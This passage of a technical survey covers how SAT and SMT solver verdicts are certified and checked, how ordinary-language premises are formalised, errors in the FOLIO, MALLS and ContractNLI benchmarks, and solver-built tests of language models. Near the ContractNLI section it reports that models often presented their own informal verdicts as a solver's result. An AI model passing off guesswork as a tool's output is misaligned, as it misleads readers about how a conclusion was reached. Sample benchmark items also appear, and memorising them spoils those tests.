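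This check catches real errors. Maltsis and Winterer (2026) found a formula that, once simplified, requires integers a and b such that 12 = b × (a / 0.57936). No integers satisfy this, because their product would have to be 6.95232. Z3 nevertheless printed "sat" and gave a model. Substituting the model's values into the formula makes it false. Z3's developers soon fixed the bug.

Formulas with "all" take more work to check. If the countermodel has only a few objects, a program can go through them one by one. If the domain is all the integers, confirming the formula means showing that no integer violates it, which is itself an "unsat" question.

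### Checking an "unsat" answer line by line

For an "unsat" answer, a SAT solver can write a certificate, which lists the clauses it learned during the search and ends with the empty clause. A checker tests each clause by assuming that all its literals are false and running unit propagation. If this produces a conflict, the clause follows from the earlier ones. This test is called reverse unit propagation, or RUP.

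Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four cases, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The certificate proves this by adding two clauses, each with hints that list the earlier clauses to use, in order.

| Number | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

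To check clause 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 false. This is a conflict, so x must be true in every model of the formula. Clause 6 is the empty clause, which has no literals, so the checker assumes nothing. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and this makes clause 4 false. The formula therefore has no model.

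In the certificate file, numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each list. With x as 1 and y as 2, the two steps are:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, whose only literal is 1, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. This is the LRAT format. The older DRAT format has no clause numbers or hints, so the same steps are written `1 0` and `0`, and the checker has to search for the clauses that lead to each conflict.

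The hints in an LRAT proof take up space. Pollitt reports in *Efficient Certificate Checking* that the DRAT proof takes 21 gigabytes and the LRAT proof 70. But an LRAT checker does no searching, so it is small enough for researchers to prove it correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

If someone removes clause 4, the formula becomes satisfiable, with x and y both true. Clause 5 still passes the check. But when the checker tests clause 6, it makes x and y true and finds no false clause, so it rejects the certificate.

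DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that preserve satisfiability without following from the earlier clauses. Solvers use them for symmetry breaking, such as putting pigeon 1 in hole 1. Suppose a formula consists only of x ∨ y. The clause x doesn't follow, because x could be false and y true. But no clause contains ¬x, so any assignment that satisfies the formula still does after x is switched to true, and adding the clause x preserves satisfiability. The general rule, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT), lets a solver add a clause with a literal L if resolving it with each clause that contains ¬L gives a clause that passes the RUP test.

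Certificates for hard problems can be very large. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) describes a tool that checked 174 terabytes of them for the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. The tool checked the certificates as the solver wrote them, without storing them. An LRAT certificate can also mark clauses for deletion once they are no longer needed. Deleting a clause never removes a model, so it can't make a satisfiable formula look unsatisfiable. Because of these deletions, the tool checked a certificate of about 500 gigabytes with less than 4 gigabytes of memory.

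### What an SMT certificate has to add

An SMT solver's "unsat" also depends on facts about equality, numbers and quantifiers, and the certificate has to justify these too. Philipp prints a certificate for three formulas that match the argument about Cicero and Tully: a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b). Without two bookkeeping steps about "not", it looks like this:

| Step | Clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
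| 1 | a = b | premise |
| 2 | p(a) | premise |
| 3 | ¬p(b) | negated conclusion |
| 4 | ¬(a = b) ∨ (p(a) = p(b)) | congruence |
| 5 | ¬(p(a) = p(b)) ∨ ¬p(a) ∨ p(b) | meaning of equality between truth values |
| 6 | the empty clause | propagation through 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3 |

The checker verifies step 6 in the same way as a step in LRAT. Propagation cannot produce step 4, so the checker has to confirm that the clause is a correct use of the congruence rule.

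For linear arithmetic, the certificate lists the multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a false statement, as in the work rota for Maria and Tom, and the checker redoes the sum. For an "all" formula, the certificate gives the object that replaces the variable, and the checker confirms that the instance matches. For Skolemisation, the checker must confirm that the new name appears nowhere else.

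Solvers also simplify formulas before searching, for example by turning x + x > 4 into x > 2. Certifying these rewrites is laborious because a solver has hundreds of rewriting rules, and developers have to add a justification for each one.

RAT steps can be unsafe once a theory is involved. For example, suppose a problem has the clauses "n > 5 or n < 3" and "n = 2". No clause contains the negation of n > 5, so RAT would let a solver add n > 5. The original clauses are both true when n is 2, but the added clause contradicts n = 2. In propositional logic, a variable can change its value without affecting any other variable, but n > 5 can't become true while n stays 2. Philipp's format therefore leaves RAT out.

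### How many proofs checkers can confirm

cvc5 writes its proofs in a format called the Cooperating Proof Calculus, which has more than 662 rules. Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *LEAN-SMT*, compared two checkers for it. Ethos is a fast program written in C++. Lean-SMT rebuilds each proof inside the proof assistant Lean, and Lean's small core then checks the result. The test problems were 24,817 unsatisfiable formulas from the 2024 competition for SMT solvers, all about equality, functions, linear arithmetic and quantifiers. For comparison, Mohamed and colleagues also ran SMTCoq, a formally verified checker, on proofs from the older solver veriT.

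| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs accepted | Accepted with no gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 with Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 (98%) | 18,018 (84%) |
| cvc5 with Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 (71%) | 14,099 (65%) |
| veriT with SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 (100%) | 4,178 (100%) |

A gap is a proof step that the solver did not justify. The checker skips that step and confirms the rest of the proof, so an accepted proof with gaps is incomplete.

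Lean-SMT supports only about 200 of the rules and is usually slower than Ethos, by a factor of less than ten, but it requires users to trust less code. Ethos relies on its own C++ code and on a file that defines the rules, so a wrong rule in that file could make it accept a wrong proof. cvc5's *Proof format* documentation warns that the calculus follows the solver's internal reasoning, which differs from the SMT-LIB standard in places, for example by mixing integers and real numbers.

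Coverage was much better on 5,000 problems exported from the proof assistant Isabelle. cvc5 proved 2,868 of them, and Lean-SMT accepted 2,866 of those proofs, 2,847 without gaps.

Another SMT proof checker, Carcara, reads a format called Alethe. In 2023 its developers ran it on 39,229 proofs from the solver veriT, and it rejected 378, or about 1%, because they contained incorrect steps for simplifying quantifiers or rearranging "and" and "or". A quick inspection by the developers suggested that the conclusions of those steps were sound even though the proofs were not, so a rejected proof doesn't necessarily mean the solver's answer is wrong. Carcara also skips one kind of integer step, found in 276 proofs, because checking it would be as hard as solving the problem again.

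Z3's own proofs have long been difficult to check because a single step can cover a lot of reasoning. Philipp describes an extended version of Z3 that writes detailed certificates, and two formally verified checkers for them. The tests used 3,726 queries from the verification of 20 software packages. Both checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them. The other 16 queries involve bit-vectors, and a separate program translated them into clauses and confirmed them through LRAT. Philipp designed the format for software verification queries, and it doesn't cover strings or the theory of arrays, so these results are weak evidence about other formulas.

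*Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) proposes a method that takes less work. cvc5 writes a proof in an extended DRAT format, existing SAT tools check the propositional part, and a specialised checker for each theory confirms the clauses from that theory. The paper provides checkers for two theories.

### Wrong answers that testers have found

Much of what is known about solver errors comes from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) took formulas that had triggered bugs in the past, replaced some of their parts with new ones, and ran the results through Z3 and cvc5. If one solver answered "sat" and the other "unsat", they evaluated the formula with the first solver's model. If the formula came out true, the "unsat" was wrong.

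About ten million test formulas led to 45 bug reports. The developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and had fixed 40. The reports covered 35 crashes, six invalid models and four soundness bugs, where a solver gives the opposite of the right answer. Three of the soundness bugs were in Z3 and one in cvc5. Most of the bugs existed only in unreleased development versions, although three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

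In 2026, Maltsis and Winterer reported 20 bugs in each of the two solvers after fuzzing them, along with compilers and other programs, for six months. Developers confirmed 37 of the 40 bugs.

Philipp's tests produced several wrong "unsat" answers, the kind that no model can expose:

- Z3, with its default options, printed "unsat" for a formula about a set B. The formula requires that B contains only numbers from 0 to 3, that 0 is in B, and that the union of B with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.
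- Z3, with the non-default option `sat.smt`, printed "unsat" for a formula about integer division that is true when x is −1.
- Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, two solvers for bit-vectors, mishandled names that a formula defines at the same moment. If a formula sets a to 5 and b to a together, b should take the earlier value of a, but these solvers gave it 5.
- clasp, a solver for a rule-based language called answer-set programming, reported that a program with two solutions had none. The program that normally prepares clasp's input rewrites such rules, so the bug affects only input from other tools or input written by hand.

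Philipp reported the Z3 and clasp bugs on 18 November 2026. Three days later, clasp's developers had fixed theirs, and Z3's developers had closed all three Z3 reports, two of them with a fix.

### Faulty checkers and proofs of the wrong problem

Checkers have bugs too. Philipp found that lrat-check, a widely used LRAT checker, accepts an empty clause even when its hints lead to no conflict. It accepted a "proof" that x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y contradict each other, although both are true whenever y is true. Another checker, drat-trim, read the number −010 in base eight, so it mistook variable 10 for variable 8 and reported a false contradiction. The formally verified checkers rejected all these certificates.

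A wrong label gets past a checker only if the solver is wrong and its certificate triggers a bug in the checker. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but the bug in lrat-check is worrying because a faulty solver could easily print an empty clause too early.

A correct proof can also be about the wrong formula. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored the SMT-LIB commands `push` and `pop`, which let a script add assertions temporarily and then remove them. In Philipp's example, a script asserts x = 1, removes it, and asserts x = 2. The remaining assertion is satisfiable, but Sundance kept both assertions and printed "unsat". Its proof that the two contradict each other was valid, and a verified checker accepted it.

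This mistake would be serious in an entailment test. A script that runs the two queries usually asserts C, checks, removes C, and then asserts ¬C. If the solver doesn't remove C, the second query contains both C and ¬C and is therefore unsatisfiable, so any conclusion consistent with the premises appears to follow from them.

The checker can solve this problem by reading the original input itself and confirming that the certificate starts from those formulas. Szeider goes further and recommends writing the formula inside Lean, so that the final theorem refers to that exact formula. Neither method helps if the English premises were translated into the wrong formulas.

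### What to keep for each label

The two queries of an entailment test produce evidence for each reference label, and a benchmark author can store that evidence with the label.

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C follows | a model of the premises, and a certificate for P with ¬C |
| C is contradicted | a model of the premises, and a certificate for P with C |
| C is undetermined | a model of P with C, and a model of P with ¬C |

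Undetermined conclusions are generally the hardest for a solver to establish, but the label is the easiest to check afterwards. It needs no certificate, only two models of the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. A false "unsat" makes an undetermined conclusion seem to follow from the premises or contradict them, so a language model that correctly answers "undetermined" is marked wrong.

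If no checker covers the formulas, the next best option is to run a second solver. Z3 and cvc5 come from different teams and have separate code, so they are unlikely to share an accidental bug. When they disagree, checking the formulas against the model from the solver that printed "sat" usually shows which one is wrong, as it did for Sun, Yang and Zhou. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than a certificate, and agreement between two versions of the same solver is weaker still, because old bugs can survive in both.

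For small problems, a short script can check the answer more directly by trying every case. A formula with 20 variables has about a million cases. This also works for a puzzle about a fixed list of people once a program has expanded the quantifiers.

It is also sensible to use a released version of the solver with its default options, and to write the formulas with equality, functions and linear arithmetic where possible. Two of the Z3 errors that Philipp found need unusual options, and 11 of the Once4All bugs involved theories that are new or supported by only one solver. One exception to using the default options is the model-finding option that cvc5 needs to print "sat" on formulas with quantifiers.

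### How likely an error is on a small formula

None of these studies measured how often solvers are wrong on the short formulas in reasoning tests, but they allow a rough estimate. The checkers in Philipp's study confirmed all 3,726 of Z3's "unsat" answers. If Z3 were wrong on more than about 1 in 1,200 such queries, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors in that many answers. This estimate assumes that errors are independent, and it may not hold for reasoning problems because the queries came from software verification.

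Solvers fail more often under fuzzing, which tests them on much stranger input. In the Once4All tests, 727 of about ten million formulas triggered a bug, or roughly one in 14,000. Sun, Yang and Zhou built these formulas from earlier bug triggers, and their average length was nearly 5,000 characters. Most of the bugs were crashes, which are easier to notice than wrong labels because they leave an item without a label.

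Solvers can get even short formulas wrong. The set formula that Z3 got wrong has three conditions, and the script that Sundance got wrong has two. The choice of theory matters more than length. Arguments about named people, "all" and "some", and small sums use the oldest and most heavily tested parts of a solver, which probably gets fewer than one label in a thousand wrong on them. There is no good basis for an estimate for problems about finite sets, or problems that mix integers with real-valued functions, so a certificate or a second solver is worth the extra time.

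## What does a verdict say about premises written in ordinary language?

People who ask whether a conclusion follows usually start with sentences, such as a clause in a contract or a paragraph in a test. Someone first has to translate those sentences into formulas, a step called formalisation. The verdict applies to the text only if the formulas mean what the sentences mean. A certificate or a second solver can confirm the verdict about the formulas, but no proof checker can confirm that the translation is correct, because the original text is in ordinary language.

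### Formalising one short argument

Suppose an airline and a kennel supply these premises:

1. An animal may travel in the cabin only if it is vaccinated.
2. All the dogs in the kennel are not vaccinated.
3. Rex is a dog in the kennel.

The conclusion is that Rex may not travel in the cabin, and most readers would accept it.

The first step is to choose predicates. Let animal(x), dog(x), kennel(x) and vaccinated(x) have their obvious meanings, and let cabin(x) mean "x may travel in the cabin". Being a dog and being in the kennel need separate predicates. If we used a single predicate, kenneldog(x), for both, a solver could not get from "Rex is a kenneldog" to "Rex is a dog", because it treats kenneldog and dog as unrelated symbols. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports this mistake in a system where GPT-4 writes formulas and the theorem prover Prover9 tests them. GPT-4 had turned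 "Nazi German politician" into one predicate, so the prover could not conclude that the man in question was German.

Next comes "only if". The first premise makes vaccination necessary for travel, so the arrow runs from travel to vaccination:

∀x (animal(x) ∧ cabin(x) → vaccinated(x))

With the arrow reversed, the formula would allow every vaccinated animal into the cabin and would not restrict the others. "If" and "only if" are easy to confuse, and the formula is still well-formed when they are swapped.

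The second premise becomes ∀x (dog(x) ∧ kennel(x) → ¬vaccinated(x)), and the third becomes dog(rex) ∧ kennel(rex). The negated conclusion is cabin(rex).

Given these four formulas, a solver prints "sat". In its countermodel, Rex is an unvaccinated dog who may travel in the cabin and is not an animal. The first premise restricts only animals, and no formula makes dogs animals. Readers assume that dogs are animals, but the solver uses only the formulas it is given. With the extra premise ∀x (dog(x) → animal(x)), Rex is an animal, so travelling would require him to be vaccinated, which contradicts the second premise. The solver then prints "unsat", so the conclusion follows.

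Olausson and colleagues saw the same gap in their tests. Prover9 received formulas for "when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book *Walden*", but it could not derive that Harry gains knowledge because the formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person.

The second premise, "All the dogs are not vaccinated", can also mean that not all of them are vaccinated, just as "all that glitters is not gold" means that not everything that glitters is gold. The formula is then ¬∀x (dog(x) ∧ kennel(x) → vaccinated(x)). The "not" has wider scope here, meaning that it applies to the whole "all" statement. Under this reading, Rex may be vaccinated and free to travel while another dog in the kennel is unvaccinated.

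| Formalisation | "Rex may not travel in the cabin" |
|---|---|
| No kennel dog is vaccinated, and dogs are animals | follows |
| The same, without "dogs are animals" | undetermined |
| The same as the first, with the "only if" arrow reversed | undetermined |
| The same as the first, but "not every kennel dog is vaccinated" | undetermined |

The reversed arrow is a mistake and the missing fact about dogs is an oversight, but the last row is a defensible reading of the English sentence, and a correct solver gives it a different verdict. The airline could find out which reading is right only by asking the kennel what it meant.

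### Facts that the text leaves out

The parental-leave rule from the AWS example has another kind of gap. Readers who think it denies leave to someone with only six months of service are assuming that the rule book lists every way to qualify.

This is the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that cannot be derived is treated as false. People read a train timetable this way when they conclude that no train runs at 3 a.m. because none is listed. Entailment and the two-query test use the open-world assumption, under which a statement that can be neither derived nor refuted stays undetermined.

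*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can switch between the two readings. In one example, a rule allows a software service to go live if it has passed its unit tests and has deployment approval. A record shows that Service F has passed its unit tests but does not mention approval. The question is whether Service F may go live.

| Reading | What happens to a statement that cannot be derived | "Service F may go live" |
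|---|---|---|
| Open world | it stays unknown | unknown |
| Closed world | it counts as false | false |
| Local closed world | it counts as false only if the record is declared complete on that subject | false if the list of services that may go live is complete, otherwise unknown |

The closed-world reading can also make an undetermined statement true. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced a widely used set of reasoning problems in both open-world and closed-world versions. One example includes these sentences: Erin is young, blue people are kind, anyone who is young and not kind is big, and anyone who is big and young is quiet. Nothing shows that Erin is kind, so under the closed-world reading she is not kind, which makes her big and therefore quiet. Under the open-world reading she might be kind, so whether she is quiet is undetermined.

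To get the closed-world answer from an SMT solver, a user can add the missing denial, "Erin is not kind", as a premise. But the right denials depend on everything else in the text. If the text also stated that Erin is blue, she would be kind, and the closed-world answer to "Is Erin quiet?" would change from true to false. In contrast, a new premise never undoes an entailment, because it can only remove cases.

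The closed-world assumption can create a contradiction. Suppose the only premise is that Ann or Bob has the key. Neither "Ann has the key" nor "Bob has the key" follows from it, so the assumption treats both as false, which contradicts the premise. Raymond Reiter, who introduced the two terms in 1978, showed that this cannot happen in databases restricted to Horn clauses, according to a passage quoted in *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024). A Horn clause has at most one positive literal, so it cannot express "Ann or Bob has the key".

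Some answer keys described as open-world still differ from entailment. The labelling procedure of Belardinelli and colleagues applies rules only forwards, from conditions to conclusion. On the dry-path argument it would label "it rained" unknown, because no rule leads from a dry path to anything about rain, whereas a solver finds that the premises contradict it. A similar difference may explain some disputed ProofWriter labels. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) reports six problems that ProofWriter labels "unknown" although their answers can be proved true or false. At least two of the proofs work by contradiction, which is impossible by applying rules only forwards.

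Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and tested six language models on each one under all three readings, stating in each prompt which reading to use. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer depends on the reading. Overall accuracy ranged from 71% to 99.9%, but the models got all three versions right in 18% to 99% of those 192 scenarios. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 96% overall, but when the prompt declared the relevant part of the record complete, it correctly answered "false" only 57% of the time and often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes, so unclear questions probably don't explain the other models' errors.

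The errors also affected decisions. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, five of the six asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases that called for a denial. The scenarios come from templates and their wording is uniform, so these figures measure how well a model follows a stated convention. They don't measure which convention a model would choose if the prompt mentioned none.

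### Wrong formulas in two standard test sets

Researchers often use two data sets to test translation into logic. FOLIO contains short stories, each with a conclusion to judge, and gives every sentence both in English and as a formula. MALLS contains about 28,000 English sentences, each with a formula written by GPT-4. If a formula is wrong, a language model that translates its sentence correctly will lose points.

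In 2023, Olausson and colleagues dropped 22 of the 204 problems in FOLIO's validation set. Four had a formula with unbalanced parentheses, ten had a different number of formulas than premises, and eight had a label that disagreed with Prover9's verdict on the formulas. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reported annotation errors in at least seven problems in FOLIO's training set.

Checks like these miss a formula that is well formed and gives the expected verdict but misstates its sentence. To find such errors, a person has to compare the formula with the sentence. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, made this comparison for FOLIO's whole validation set and the first 100 test items of MALLS. Two reviewers trained in logic each checked half and then checked the other's half.

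| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| of which badly formed | 29 | 3 |
| of which well formed but wrong in meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous English sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |

The reviewers initially disagreed about whether the formula was correct in 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, and they settled these cases by discussion. As a control, they checked 213 logic-course formulas that instructors had already validated, and found none wrong.

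The FOLIO figure counts a whole story of about six sentences as one item. If each faulty story contains just one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. The higher, per-story figure matters more for an entailment test, because one wrong premise can change the verdict on every conclusion drawn from the story.

Small errors that a person would easily read past can stop a solver from reaching the right verdict. In a story about a club member called Bonnie, the original formulas spell her name both "bonnie" and "bonne", so a solver treats her as two people. The conclusion, that Bonnie often performs in school talent shows, uses the predicate "Perform", while the premises use "PerformOftenIn", so the solver can't connect what the premises imply about her performances to the conclusion.

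Other errors change the meaning of the sentence. For the MALLS sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities," GPT-4's formula reverses the implication, so it means that every relaxing vacation includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities.

Ambiguity is a separate problem, since no correction can remove it. Brunello and colleagues count a sentence as ambiguous if it has several defensible formulas that aren't equivalent. They list recurring causes:

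- "Either … or" may or may not exclude both.
- "Some pets" may mean at least one or at least two.
- "X if P" may state one sufficient condition or define X.
- "A child has a mother" may describe every child or a particular one.

Their example is "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds". Suppose Coco is one of his pets and is a monkey. "Coco is not a bird" follows if "either … or" means "not both". Otherwise, the conclusion is undetermined without the added premise that no monkey is a bird.

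Z3's verdict on FOLIO's original formulas differs from FOLIO's own label 18% of the time, but Brunello and colleagues corrected only 17 labels, which they describe as about 8.4% of the data set. That percentage fits the 202 conclusions, the only items that carry a label, rather than all 275 items. If the 18% also refers to conclusions, it amounts to about 36 disagreements. Even if all 17 wrong labels are among them, more than half of the disagreements have another cause, mostly faulty formulas. Replacing every label with Z3's verdict would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed.

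The corrections also changed language models' scores. Brunello and colleagues gave each sentence and a list of predicates to three small models, and used Z3 to test whether each model's formula was equivalent to the reference formula.

| Language model | FOLIO before | FOLIO after | MALLS before | MALLS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
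| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

On the original FOLIO formulas, the three models are within 3.4 points of one another. After correction, Gemma leads by almost 13 points, so the faulty reference had hidden most of the difference. Fairer scoring explains only part of the gain, because in the second test the models also received the corrected list of predicates, which made the task easier. On the unambiguous items, Gemma reaches 82.7% on FOLIO and 93.9% on MALLS.

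Reviewing a whole data set by hand takes a lot of work, so Brunello and colleagues tried using a language model to decide which items a person should review first. If Gemma's verdicts set the order, 90% of FOLIO's formulas would be correct after a person had reviewed 20% of the items, compared with 76% of the items in random order. The method depends on the model rarely flagging a correct formula, and on FOLIO Gemma did so about 3% of the time.

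### Contracts relabelled by strict entailment

Unlike FOLIO's sentences, contracts are not written with logic in mind. ContractNLI is a data set built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a premise from a contract with a hypothesis, and annotators labelled each hypothesis as entailed, contradicted or neutral. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) relabelled part of the data set using the two-query test.

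| Old label | New label | Items |
|---|---|---|
| entailed | undetermined | 71 |
| contradicted | undetermined | 18 |
| undetermined | entailed | 14 |
| undetermined | contradicted | 4 |
| entailed | contradicted | 1 |
| contradicted | entailed | 1 |

One premise requires the recipient of confidential information to use it "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The hypothesis follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, even though the two rules sound the same, so Wang and colleagues labelled it undetermined. They also labelled as undetermined the step from "all information disclosed, regardless of the way or form" to information conveyed verbally.

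The study's sample sizes are inconsistent. The text gives 400 relabelled items, but the new labels add up to 500 (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 undetermined). Wang and colleagues then added altered hypotheses that supply a missing assumption, which brought the total to 610. The figure of 500 fits the rest of the paper better. The altered hypotheses are all entailed or contradicted, so there would still be 295 undetermined items. That is 48% of 610, which matches the paper's score for always choosing the most common label. If the sample was 500, the old labels included 210 entailed items, and a third of them became undetermined.

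The two annotators had written guidelines and training in formal reasoning, but they agreed on only 81% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. Most disagreements were between "entailed" and "undetermined", and a logician made the final choice. The guidelines required annotators to mark ambiguous or poorly worded items as undetermined and flag them for separate review, so some of the 295 labels may reflect doubt about the wording rather than a logical finding.

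Wang and colleagues compared four ways of classifying the items, using five language models:

- The model answers directly, with the annotation guidelines as its prompt.
- The model answers directly, with the detailed prompt otherwise used for writing formulas.
- The model writes formulas and then gives its own verdict on them.
- The model writes formulas and Z3 gives the verdict.

| Language model | Direct | Direct, detailed prompt | Formulas, model's verdict | Formulas, Z3's verdict |
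|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Writing formulas first and then judging them gave the best score for three of the five models, while DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did slightly better with direct answers. Z3's verdicts were less accurate than the model's own verdicts in every row because of errors in the formulas. Strictness can't explain the gap, since the reference labels are strict too, and Z3 would reproduce them if the formulas were right. After three rounds of repairs, 23.6% of DeepSeek's formulas and 28.7% of Llama's still did not run, and these counted as errors. Excluding them raises DeepSeek's score with Z3 from 45% to about 59%. Other formulas ran but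 contained rules that were not in the contract, such as obligations that outlast the agreement.

When the models answered directly, their most common error was to label an undetermined hypothesis as entailed, which Claude did in 20.3% of all items and DeepSeek in 12.1%. With Z3's verdict, these errors fell to 3.9% and 1.1%, but the opposite error, labelling an entailed hypothesis as undetermined, rose from 2.5% to 5.4% for Claude and from 9.8% to 21.5% for DeepSeek. The other three models showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the text with their own assumptions, whereas the solver uses only what the formulas contain.

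They also found that models often present informal judgement as a solver's result. In the third method, the model had to predict the classification that the solver would give. It often reported "entailed" or "contradicted" when running Z3 on the same formulas showed that the hypothesis was undetermined. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen if formulas that did not run are excluded. A reader who sees formulas followed by a verdict could easily believe that a solver had derived the verdict from the formulas.

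### Strict entailment or shared background?

The relabelling raises the question of whether the original annotators or the logicians were right about the 71 hypotheses. One view is that strict entailment is the proper standard because it leaves the least room for opinion. Once the formulas are fixed, anyone with a solver gets the same label. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) goes further and sets its problems entirely in abstract symbols, so that a program can check every answer and a language model gets little help from remembered facts. Strictness also has practical value in contracts. The parties may later disagree about whether an agreement states the purpose of a disclosure, and a reader who assumes that it does has missed this risk.

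The opposing view is that the strict standard gives wrong verdicts on ordinary reasoning, since people leave out what they expect others to know. *PragReST* (2026) holds that understanding language requires recovering speakers' unstated assumptions. *Let's CONFER* (2025) describes one common kind, presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted that usually survives when the sentence is negated. Both "Tom has stopped smoking" and "Tom has not stopped smoking" suggest that Tom used to smoke. A formula that uses one predicate for "has stopped smoking" omits this assumption, so a solver would find it undetermined whether Tom used to smoke.

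The strict standard also depends on shared background knowledge more than it appears to. Wang and colleagues' guidelines sensibly treat "the company may disclose information" as entailed by "the company must disclose information". But if "may" and "must" become two separate predicates, a solver will report the conclusion as undetermined unless someone adds the rule that whatever is required is permitted. The annotators relied on that rule, which comes from the meaning of the words and is not stated in the contract. Strict labelling therefore still requires deciding which unstated facts belong to the language and which are outside knowledge, and careful annotators disagree about this.

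Language models do not apply one standard consistently either. When a speaker says "some students passed", listeners usually infer that not all did. In logic, "some" is compatible with "all", so this inference is invalid. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept each model's weights fixed and varied how long it reasoned before answering. In 30 of 40 open models, longer reasoning made the everyday reading of "some", "or", or both less common. For "some", it fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 21 in GPT-5. Models often gave the everyday reading when stopped early, but dropped it when they reasoned for longer. Four open models moved the other way. The same model can therefore look more or less logical depending on how long it reasons, although its ability to work out what follows from a fixed set of formulas may be unchanged.

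The two views conflict less when the background is written down. Each unstated fact can become an extra premise, as "dogs are animals" did in the argument about Rex. A conclusion that follows from the stated premises alone still follows with these additions, unless the background changes the reading of a stated premise, as evidence that the kennel meant "not all the dogs" would. If the stated premises leave a conclusion undetermined, the added premises may prove or contradict it.

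If the formalisation is right, this gives the two kinds of disagreement with a solver different weight. A language model that answers "undetermined" when the conclusion follows is wrong whether or not outside knowledge counts. A language model that answers "follows" when the solver finds the conclusion undetermined may have reasoned badly, or it may have used a fact that any reader would supply. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to find out which fact the model used, or state in the prompt that outside knowledge doesn't count.

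Wang and colleagues propose that the solver could help find the missing fact. For an undetermined hypothesis, it would search for a smallest set of additional assumptions that would make the hypothesis entailed or contradicted, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. In the disclosure example, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose for which the information was disclosed.

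## How do solvers supply the answer key for tests of language models, and what have the tests shown?

FOLIO's faulty formulas and the disputed contract labels both arose because someone had to find formulas for existing sentences. A test author can instead generate a formula, have a solver label it, and then put it into words. This way, the author knows which formula the sentences are meant to express, though the wording may still not match it.

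### Formula first, words second

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, used this method to produce 2,100 puzzles. Each one tells a short story, lists some conditions and asks whether all of them can hold at once. One story is about three musicians who each decide whether to play jazz, rock, both or neither. A puzzle of this kind takes four steps to make:

1. A program generates a formula made of clauses, such as c, ¬b ∨ a, ¬a and ¬c ∨ b.
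2. A SAT solver labels the formula, in this case as unsatisfiable.
3. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o invents a story and gives each variable a meaning. Here a is "Alice performs in jazz", b is "Bob performs in jazz" and c is "Carol performs in rock".
4. GPT-4o turns each clause into a condition. For example, ¬c ∨ b becomes "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz".

The four conditions cannot all be true. Carol performs in rock, so Bob performs in jazz, and therefore Alice does too, but one condition is that she does not. This is another form of the entailment test, because three of the conditions entail "Alice performs in jazz" and the other is its negation.

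Each puzzle then goes through two automatic checks. In one, GPT-4o compares the conditions with the clauses and looks for any that are missing, added or changed. In the other, a language model translates the conditions back into a formula, and a SAT solver tests whether the verdict is unchanged. Wei and colleagues discarded every puzzle that failed either check, then reviewed a sample of 100 by hand. The stories and the meanings of the variables were right in all 100, and the wording of the conditions was right in 97%. One faulty condition should have meant "if Dr. Brown is assigned project 0, then Dr. Brown is assigned project 1", but GPT-4o added a "not" to the first half.

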